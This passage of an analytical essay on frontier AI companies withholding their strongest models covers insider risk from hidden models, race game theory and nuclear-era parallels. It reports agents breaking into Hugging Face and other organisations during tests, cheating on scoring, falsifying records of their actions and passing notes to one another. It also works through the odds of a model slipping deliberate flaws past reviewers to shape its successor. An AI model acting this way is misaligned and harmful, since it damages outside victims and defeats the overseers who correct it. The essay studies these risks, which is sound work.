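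3. The model uses this access to alter the next model's training data, code or tests, so that its successor shares the goal or is harder to monitor.
4. The successor does well on those tests, and the company gives it more work and less supervision.

The third step is the hardest for the model. If reviewers catch 98% of deliberate flaws, a model that plants only one will probably fail. Planting 50 gives it about a 64% chance of getting at least one through, but reviewers will also catch about 49, which should alarm them. The scenario therefore depends on reviewers mistaking the flaws they catch for ordinary errors, which is plausible because AI-written code contains many ordinary errors.

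The second scenario could happen even with an aligned model. A withheld model becomes good enough at AI research to set off rapid self-improvement inside the company. The few people who control it gain abilities, perhaps in hacking or persuasion, that nobody else knows exist, so courts, regulators, journalists and competitors can't restrain their use. Stix and colleagues fear that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

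Such a secret is hard to keep in a company with thousands of employees, some of whom talk to reporters, but far fewer people may have access to any one model. OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The first scenario has a partial precedent, while the second remains hypothetical because there is no publicly known case of anyone using a hidden model to gain power in this way.

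### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in a training run began leaving each other notes on an internal server in mid-May, after the company accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI noticed around the same time.

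On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but the people on call decided not to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board.

The agents set up a new board the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat on it. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, but most of the damage came from agents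 using a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. It announced on 16 July that AI agents had broken in, and according to The Record, the company had already reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI found agents breaking into its own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

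OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The public learned of the attack within five days of its start and of OpenAI's role within ten, but it might have taken much longer if Hugging Face had been less alert.

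In this incident, as in the first scenario, misbehaviour carried over from one set of agents to the next. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board was running, and agents using that model later built the second. On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain control of a server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by unintended methods.

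Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But the agents did all of this to score well on a test. Nobody has reported evidence that they had a longer-term goal or meant to influence later models.

### Other break-ins and escapes

| Whose agents, and where they went | When | Who brought it to light | When the public learned whose agents they were |
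|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 21 July |
| Anthropic's, into three organisations | From April | Anthropic | 30 July |
| Meta's, into one company | May | The Information, then Meta | 5 August |
| OpenAI's, onto a German wiki | From May | Outside researchers and Reuters | Early September |
| OpenAI's, into RubyGems | May | Outside researchers | Mid-September |
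| Google's, into three companies | May | *The Wall Street Journal*, then Google | 18 September |
| OpenAI's, onto Wikimedia sites | From May | The Wikimedia Foundation | Early October |

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had got into real organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. It reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

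Claude was supposed to attack fictional companies in a closed environment run by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking skills. The environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction clarifying that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape".

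The three Claude models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data and didn't stop when it recognised that the company was real. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it wasn't on the real internet and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into one company but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The model that stopped was also the newest, which Anthropic finds cautiously encouraging, but three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

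Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) cites a report by The Information that identifies Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta released that model in July, so customers were already using it when they learned about the break-in. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini got into three companies' systems and, like Anthropic's research model, stopped after identifying them as real.

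Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that these cases were substantially one problem at one supplier. A badly configured test environment is mostly evidence about how companies manage suppliers, so the cases are less alarming than if four companies had independently lost control of their models. This is a fair correction to the early news coverage, but it is only partly reassuring, because all four companies relied on the same tester and none publicly reported a problem until after the attack on Hugging Face.

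The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar problem between 25 and 28 July. It had deliberately given agents internet access for hacking tests, and in 19 of 122 attempts the agents took unauthorised action online, sometimes against real people. Most of these cases involved Mythos 5. The attacks failed, and the institute published its account about a week later, according to Willison (2026).

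Other OpenAI agents did less damage than the ones at Hugging Face but stayed hidden for longer. For about two months, agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site, to share tips on cheating in tests, making more than 15,000 edits. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June and that one agent directed the others to a backup. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site, which suggests the company had found out. The public learned of it only when Nightingale's researchers and Reuters investigated.

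The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites. It found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries. Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had also misused websites. It didn't name the sites, but *The New York Times* learned that agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

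### Why testing the finished model comes too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that a powerful model can endanger outsiders while still inside the company, through theft, misuse by staff or its own behaviour. The risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist, even if nobody is running the model. METR considers testing before release well suited to cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. It accepts that such testing also prevents many harms from AI, such as criminals using a public service for cybercrime, but doesn't think it is enough.

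The 2026 incidents support this. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face, so it would never have had a release test. Agents first reached the internet without permission during training, when there was no finished model to test. In Irregular's environment, the testing itself caused the harm. Testers run a model in its most dangerous form because they switch off safeguards to measure everything it can do.

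Testing the public models might even have reassured outsiders. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public models would have detected the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked what Claude did. If both are right, someone who tested only the public versions weeks after the break-ins could have correctly reported that the safeguards worked.

Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that recognises a test may also behave well only until the test ends. Mythos 5, by contrast, did real damage because it believed it was still in a test. A model's behaviour in a test therefore does not reliably predict what it will do when it believes something different about its surroundings.

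UK AISI suggests testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for instance when a model in training outperforms the previous best model. That could warn a company about a new hacking ability before it sets thousands of agents to work. But testing earlier means testing more, and the institute's own tests in July added to the list of incidents. Companies would need to contain and monitor tests much better before testing more often.

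OpenAI already had three warnings between late May and early July, so more tests might not have helped. It needed somebody to recognise what the warnings meant and stop the work. Apollo Research argues that outside specialists should review training runs, because they can build expertise by working with several developers. Such a specialist might have seen in May that the agents' notes were a serious problem. One who worked with all four of Irregular's customers might also have noticed the fault they shared.

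The industry had evidence of similar behaviour before the attack. In May, METR published a report on the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they tried to hide what they had done.

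### Would releasing the models have been worse?

Supporters of sealing can reply that a public release would have given far more people access to the same models. If one customer in 10,000 wanted to use such a model for an attack, a million customers would include 100 attackers, and safeguards that stopped 95 of them would leave five. Those five would intend harm, whereas OpenAI's agents were looking for a way to cheat on a test. A criminal gang with the same access to Hugging Face might have destroyed data or demanded a ransom.

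This is a good argument against releasing the research model, at least without strong safeguards. It doesn't show that sealing the model made it safe, because a company has to train and test a model before releasing it. If OpenAI had planned to sell the model in August, the agents could still have attacked Hugging Face on the same days in July. Patel's rule wouldn't have prevented the attack either, since it allows training and testing before release. For harm of this kind, release adds to the danger that already exists inside the company.

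Withholding a model can also put its victims at a disadvantage. Hugging Face's staff faced a model they had never seen and couldn't use. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) explains that they investigated the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-source model. Willison considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. OpenAI later let Hugging Face join a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models. Such restricted access can help defenders without giving criminals the same tool, though it would have helped Hugging Face more before the attack.

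On balance, withholding a model with dangerous hacking skills is safer than selling it without adequate safeguards. Withholding it keeps customers from misusing or jailbreaking it, but the model itself can still do harm if the company doesn't isolate and monitor its agents well. OpenAI did both poorly in the first half of 2026.

### How well companies detect and disclose such events

Anthropic found all three of its incidents within two days of starting to look, although the earliest dated from April and the evidence had been in its records the whole time. Companies can evidently detect such events when they look, but they weren't checking thoroughly enough before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief strategy officer says the company has since added monitoring that lets staff intervene immediately if a model in training goes online when it shouldn't.

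Nobody knows how common these events are. Anthropic's rate was six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while the AI Security Institute's was 19 out of 122, or about one in six. The rates differ largely because the tests gave agents different access and tasks, so neither is a good estimate for the industry.

The companies differed in how quickly they told the public. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident the day after it realised its agents were responsible, and Anthropic went public a week after starting its review. Google waited about seven weeks after Irregular told the companies in late July, and confirmed the break-ins only when *The Wall Street Journal* had the story. Google said the break-ins didn't warrant public disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped on its own. It did contact the affected companies.

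OpenAI's silence about the German wiki is harder to defend. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says it refused to answer. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour and promised to publish a framework of its own. It has a point, because agents often misbehave in trivial ways and a report on each case would help nobody, but more than 15,000 edits to somebody else's website aren't trivial.

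Authorities have depended on victims and companies to tell them about such incidents. The FBI heard about the attack on Hugging Face from the victim, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The European Commission, which is now preparing formal investigations, confirmed in September that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but wouldn't say when it had received it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said the transparency laws passed so far in the US wouldn't cover these events.

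Outsiders have also had little chance to check companies' accounts of their own mistakes. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and excluded the training runs in May, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, and its own response. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of how it handled the early warnings. METR acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

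The known incidents probably give a misleading picture of what withheld models do, because most left traces on other organisations' systems that victims, researchers or reporters could find. If a model altered its successor's training data, as in the first scenario, there would be no outside victim to report it.

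## What models of races say about secrecy

A company that withholds its best model also hides it from competitors, who must then decide how much risk to take without knowing how far behind they are. Economists and political scientists use game theory to study whether such secrecy slows a race or speeds it up. In their simplified mathematical models, each player chooses its best strategy given what it knows about the others. Researchers reach different answers, mainly because they make different assumptions about how close the players are and how much a small lead is worth.

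### Cutting safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's level of safety. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

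A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability usually decides the race when µ is large, but a team can often win by cutting safety when µ is small.

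Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. With two teams, their equations give these safety levels, each with a maximum of 1:

| What the teams know | Safety level |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | Both choose µ / 2e |
| Only their own capability | Each chooses c / (1 + e) |
| Everyone's capability | The leader chooses Δ / e, where Δ is its lead in capability |

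When e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose complete safety. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 50.5%, a gain of 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it would add one percentage point to the risk of disaster, a loss of 0.005, which cancels the gain.

If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team knows it will probably lose if it is careful, so it has little to lose by being careless. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it can be more careful. With these numbers, each team's safety level is half its capability.

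If both capabilities are public, the leader has to worry about a close rival. Suppose the capabilities are 1.6 and 1.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.1, and the follower could win with any safety level below 0.3. With e = 1, the follower gets nothing from losing, so it would take that chance. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2, which raises its score to 1.4, the most the follower can score with no precautions. At that safety level, the winner has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

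Three possible races with e = 1 and µ = 2 have very different risks of disaster:

| Capabilities | Teams know neither | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0% | 75% | 60% |

Revealing capabilities is therefore very harmful when two strong teams are close, and helpful when one is far ahead. It also helps a little when both teams are weak, because the leader learns that it has some room to be careful.

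Averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, the risks are:

| Enmity (e) | µ | Teams know neither | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, and complete ignorance is the safest condition in their game. In 2013 they thought this condition was close to reality, since nobody knew how hard it would be to build such an AI. It doesn't describe companies well now that they constantly test their own models. If a company hides its lead, its rivals know only their own capability, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. Secrecy reduces the risk in three rows and increases it in the other. At e = 0.5, secrecy becomes safer than openness when µ reaches about 1.7.

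Secrecy does better as µ grows because dangerous cases become rare faster than they do under openness. When capabilities are private, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which means both teams must be weak. When they are public, the winner takes large risks whenever the two teams are close in capability, even if both are strong. At full enmity, doubling µ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk to a quarter of its earlier level under secrecy, but only to a little over half under openness.

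The number of teams can affect the risk more than what they know about capabilities. With e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 33% to 67% if capabilities are private, and from 42% to 67% if they are public. When µ is very large, however, extra teams make the race safer if capabilities are private, because the winner is less likely to be weak. Several companies are competing to build frontier AI, so secrecy may make less difference to them than the two-team figures suggest.

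### How much a small lead is worth

In this game the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the team with the lower score can win. Its players are two states developing a dangerous military technology, who face the same choice between safety and speed. If one side's score is d higher than the other's, it wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)), where exp is the exponential function and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20.

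They expect m to be low early in a field, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and high when researchers are improving something they already understand. Their main finding is that public information is riskier than private information only when m is high. In the example they plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, secrecy is more dangerous until m reaches 6.

Luck helps most when capabilities are public because it makes close races safer. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a side's chances less, so it has less reason to do so. If two sides know they are exactly tied, Emery-Xu and colleagues' payoffs imply that each will choose a safety level of 2 / (m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, the risk of disaster is 90% when m is 20 and 50% when m is 4. Sides that don't know each other's capability are usually further apart in capability, so changes in m affect their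 choices less.

Even in a decisive race, secrecy may not help much. If luck plays no part, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas apply. For µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, they give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that openness is better in the early stages of a technology and secrecy is better near the end. This policy would be awkward to follow, because rivals who saw a company suddenly stop publishing might guess that it was near the end. It also requires everyone to know how decisive the race is, as the game assumes they do. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive. They warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can make a race more dangerous. Their example was excitement about language models at a time when experts thought human-level AI was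 decades away. That example now seems weaker, but a company that exaggerates how close it is to the finish could still frighten others into hurrying.

Nobody has measured m for AI. If AI speeds up AI research, a company three months ahead can use its better model to get further ahead. That makes a small lead more decisive and strengthens the case for hiding it. But so far no company has turned a lead of a few months into a permanent one. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came only two months after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result.

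In another version of the game, a loser's tests can also cause a disaster, so overall safety depends on both sides' precautions. Each side gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so both become less careful. When nobody knows any capability and enmity is at its maximum, sharing the responsibility equally can halve the safety level that each side chooses. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk also rises in the other two conditions. This version fits AI better than the original, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before anyone had won the race.

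### When a visible lead ends the race

A follower can also give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms competing for the same patent. In the simplest game, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, and both firms learn at the same speed. The patent would pay for one firm's research but not for both firms'.

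If one firm starts slightly earlier, the other might still win by luck, but it can never overtake the leader in experience. Both know that if they keep going, the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile whatever the other does. The leader therefore has no reason to quit, and the follower drops out immediately, even if its chance of winning is almost as good.

Hidden progress changes this. In another of their games, a firm needs a fixed number of steps to finish. In each period it can do nothing, take one step cheaply or take two steps at more than double the cost, and it sees its rival's progress one period late. For example, let the patent be worth 90, a single step cost 4 and a double step cost 10:

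- If the firms are tied with three steps to go, both take double steps for two periods. They spend 40 between them, whereas a firm with no competitor would take three single steps for 12.
- If the leader has three steps to go and the follower four, the leader takes a double step 71% of the time. The follower quits 95% of the time and otherwise takes a double step, hoping to draw level.
- If the follower is two or more steps behind, it quits, and the leader slows to single steps.

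In the second case, the firms have to be unpredictable. If the leader always went slowly, the follower would catch up. If it always hurried, the follower would give up and the leader would then be wasting its money. Halving the delay in seeing a rival's progress also halves the largest gap at which a follower will keep trying. As the delay shrinks to zero, any lead ends the race. Secrecy therefore keeps both firms racing, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' game suggests the opposite for two strong teams that are close together.

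The firms in these games slow down to save money, since the games don't include safety as a choice. An AI company could in principle use the same freedom to test its models for longer. But AI companies don't fit the assumptions that make followers quit. Coming second is still worth a great deal, as the revenues of both OpenAI and Anthropic show. A company that is behind can also overtake the leader with a new method. In a third game, Fudenberg and colleagues show that a follower may stay in the race if research has separate stages, because it could complete the first stage before the leader. They also caution that followers can have good reason to continue if discovery is uncertain enough and information arrives late enough.

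Later work on patent races treats secrecy as the normal condition. *Preemption Games with Private Information* analyses firms whose progress changes randomly and stays hidden throughout. Surprisingly, it finds that stronger patent rights need not lead firms to disclose more of their innovations. If AI companies behave similarly, better legal protection for their inventions might not persuade them to reveal their withheld models.

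For states, a wide gap doesn't always reduce the risk either. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in related work, a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high. A desperate laggard may accept a dangerous technology because it considers defeat nearly as bad as a disaster.

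The leader might be able to persuade the laggard to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* examines a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither side has to enforce the pact if both do better by keeping it, but when the rewards of being first are high, whether they do depends on the size of the gap between them. Both would therefore need a fairly good idea of how large the gap is, and secrecy makes it harder to estimate.

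### Sharing methods and revealing results

In Armstrong and colleagues' game, learning how capable its rivals are doesn't make a team more capable, but publishing code or research methods helps rivals catch up. With public capabilities and e = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8. If it shares its methods and the lead shrinks to 0.2, its safety level falls to 0.2.

Bostrom (2017) makes the same argument without equations in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Suppose a company finishes building an advanced AI and then needs six months to design and test a way of controlling it. With a nine-month lead, it can do this work and still be first. If openness has cut its lead to two months, someone less careful would overtake it during the work. A close race also makes it hard to use safety measures that reduce performance, such as one that makes an AI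 run a hundred times slower.

This is a good argument for keeping weights and training methods secret, but it depends on the leader using the time well. A company that uses its lead to get further ahead gains no safety from secrecy. Bostrom's six months may also be longer than any lead secrecy can now protect, since Amodei says the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Bostrom is less sure whether openness about capabilities is good. It would help governments and the public prepare and might direct more money to safety research where the danger is greatest, but it could intensify the race. He considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially helpful in safety work because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether an AI is safe than about whether it works.

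Openness about a company's goals can help too. If rivals expect to benefit from each other's success, they have less reason to cut corners on safety, which corresponds to lower enmity (e) in the games. When capabilities are public and the leader is 0.2 ahead, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4.

Bostrom notes that openness has fewer drawbacks while advanced AI is still far off, because the information will have spread by the time it matters. A company could start open and become secretive later. But if it can reverse its policy so easily, rivals have little reason to trust its promise to share the benefits.

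Bostrom also mentions that a developer might disclose information only to selected audiences. The games leave out this possibility because they include no regulator, but it matters a great deal for withheld models. A regulator that knew each company's capabilities and precautions could set a minimum level of safety without telling competitors anything. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, a minimum safety level of 0.9 would limit the risk of disaster to 10%, whatever the teams knew about each other. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, and real safety can't be reduced to a single number. But confidential reports to the government needn't inform rivals, so the danger of a close public race is a weak argument against them.

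### Hidden strength as a cause of war

Governments have more at stake than companies because a misjudgement between them can lead to war. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) notes that war is costly, so two rational states should almost always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that they may fail mainly because each has private information about its strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or because they can't trust each other to keep a deal.

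Suppose countries A and B both want something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 15. If both believe that A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects 45 from fighting and B expects 25. Any deal that gives A more than 45 and less than 75 is better for both than war.

Now suppose A secretly has an AI model that raises its chance of winning to 95%. A expects 80 from a war and won't accept less in a settlement. B doesn't know about the model, so it still expects 25 from fighting and won't offer A more than 75, which means no deal satisfies both. If B knew about the model, it would expect to lose more than it gained from a war and would accept a much worse settlement.

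A can't solve this just by telling B about the model, because A would have the same reason to claim it had one if it didn't. A convincing demonstration might also help B prepare a defence. Some evidence is hard to fake, such as a proof of a famous theorem, but B would learn little from it about what the model could do in a war.

Revealing the model to B too early can also cause a war. Suppose B discovers that A will have the model next year. B still expects 25 from fighting today, but next year A will demand at least 80, leaving B with at most 20. A could promise better terms, but nobody could force it to keep the promise once it had the model. B may therefore prefer to attack now. A LessWrong essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both of Fearon's reasons to superintelligence and treats this lack of trust as the greater danger. If that is right, ending secrecy would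 remove one cause of war but could make the other worse, unless states also had a way to enforce agreements.

Hidden strength can prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down, even though they don't fight wars and courts can enforce many of their contracts. If two companies each secretly think they are ahead, each will believe it has more to lose from a pause. An evaluator both trust could tell them roughly where they stand without revealing their methods. This might help them agree, but learning that they are almost level could also frighten them into going faster.

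### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Real companies know more about each other than players in the games who know only their own capability, but less than players who know everything. They can test each other's public models and learn from leaks and from staff who change jobs. So hiding or revealing a model probably changes companies' behaviour less than the games suggest, unless the model is much stronger or weaker than rivals had guessed.

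| Work | Effect of hiding a lead | Assumption behind the answer | Do AI developers meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually lowers risk when enmity is high; can raise it when enmity is lower and cutting safety wins races | The highest score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster | Poorly. Luck matters, and models have done harm during training and testing |
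| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Lowers risk if small leads are decisive; raises it otherwise | Everyone knows how decisive the race is | No. AI that speeds up AI research may make small leads decisive, but nobody knows how soon |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Keeps followers in the race | The prize can't support two firms, and a follower that can see it is behind can't overtake | Mostly not. Second place is profitable, and followers can overtake |
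| Bostrom | Hiding methods gives the leader time to pause; hiding capabilities has mixed effects | The leader has a long enough lead and spends it on safety | Partly. Anthropic has delayed a training run, but leads are short and no law requires a pause |
| Fearon | Can cause war by misjudgement, though revealing a coming lead can provoke an attack | Rivals can't verify each other's claims or enforce promises | Governments largely do. Companies can use contracts and outside evaluators |

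## What past and present races show about hidden capability

Historians can test these ideas on the nuclear races of the 1940s and 1950s by comparing what one side hid with what the other side believed and did. The evidence for AI is newer and weaker, and consists mostly of dates, company statements and what unnamed insiders have told reporters.

### The German bomb project

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would use it to build an atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of this danger. One clue he cited was that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

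The German army started a uranium project, but in early 1942 it concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who continued to fund research only modestly. That summer the US Army took over the American effort, soon known as the Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

The Americans did not find strong evidence that Germany had no bomb until November 1944, when an intelligence team read a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. For more than two years, the Allies had been racing a rival that had almost given up. The project continued even after this discovery. Joseph Rotblat left on grounds of conscience, but almost everyone else stayed, and the US tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

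Secrecy had the opposite effect on the Germans. Their physicists thought they were ahead, so they had little reason to demand more money. In August 1945 ten of them were being held at an English country house, where hidden microphones recorded their disbelief at the news from Hiroshima. Germany might not have been able to afford a bomb even if it had known about the American one.

The Allies kept some precautions even while they feared losing the race for the atomic bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The paper places this after Germany's defeat, but scientists were already studying the danger in 1942, when they still expected a German bomb.

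### Flyorov and the silent journals

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one.

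The Americans had stopped publishing to keep useful results from Germany. This protected the results, but the silence showed an expert that the subject had become important. Flyorov's letter was one cause of the Soviet programme, along with reports of British bomb research that spies had already sent to Moscow. The Soviet government ordered work to resume in September 1942 but kept it small until August 1945, when it began a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima.

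Flyorov could draw his conclusion because he knew how much the Americans normally published. AI companies already keep most of their training methods secret, so a competitor would learn little from a slight drop in what they publish. A sudden break in regular releases would reveal more. Anthropic gave its reasons when it paused releases in November 2026, so rivals had less need to guess, though they may not have believed the explanation.

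### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies couldn't count the missiles, so they estimated how many Soviet industry could build.

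| Date of the American estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 by mid-1959 at the latest, and about 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in service |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in service |
| Actual number, 1961 | About 4 |

US estimates of the number of Soviet ICBMs fell in 1961, in large part because of photographs from the Corona spy satellites, which first returned film in August 1960. The Soviet Union had decided not to mass-produce its first ICBM, which was large and clumsy, and Khrushchev had hidden how few it had through secrecy and boasting.

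John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. As president he sped up production of Polaris submarines and Minuteman missiles, even though his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap. The US eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The false estimates contributed to the buildup by making it much harder to argue for restraint, but the air force also wanted more missiles and many politicians found the gap useful.

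Disclosing the truth also caused trouble. In October 1961 the US announced publicly that it was well ahead. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs.

An AI company could also hide a disappointing model. Competitors who estimated the model's abilities from the number of chips the company owned would repeat the mistake of 1957 by assuming that a rival had built what it was able to build.

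### How AI companies react to one another

Companies have reacted within days or weeks to both released and withheld models. There is little evidence yet about rumours.

| What competitors learned | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 (20 January 2025) | OpenAI promised to bring some launches forward and released o3-mini | 11 days |
| OpenAI announced its withheld olympiad model (19 July 2025) | Google DeepMind announced its own gold-medal result | 2 days |
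| Google released Gemini 3 (18 November 2025) | OpenAI declared a "code red" and released GPT-5.2 | 23 days |
| Anthropic announced Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) | OpenAI unveiled GPT-5.4-Cyber, also for selected users | About a week |
| The same announcement | DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time | About 10 weeks |
| Insiders described far stronger internal models to Axios (24 November 2026) | None known by 5 December | – |

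One to three weeks is too short to train a major new model, so the companies responded mostly by launching things they already had. For example, OpenAI had said before R1 came out that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away. A competitor's news can still make a launch more dangerous, because a company that launches earlier than planned usually has less time for testing.

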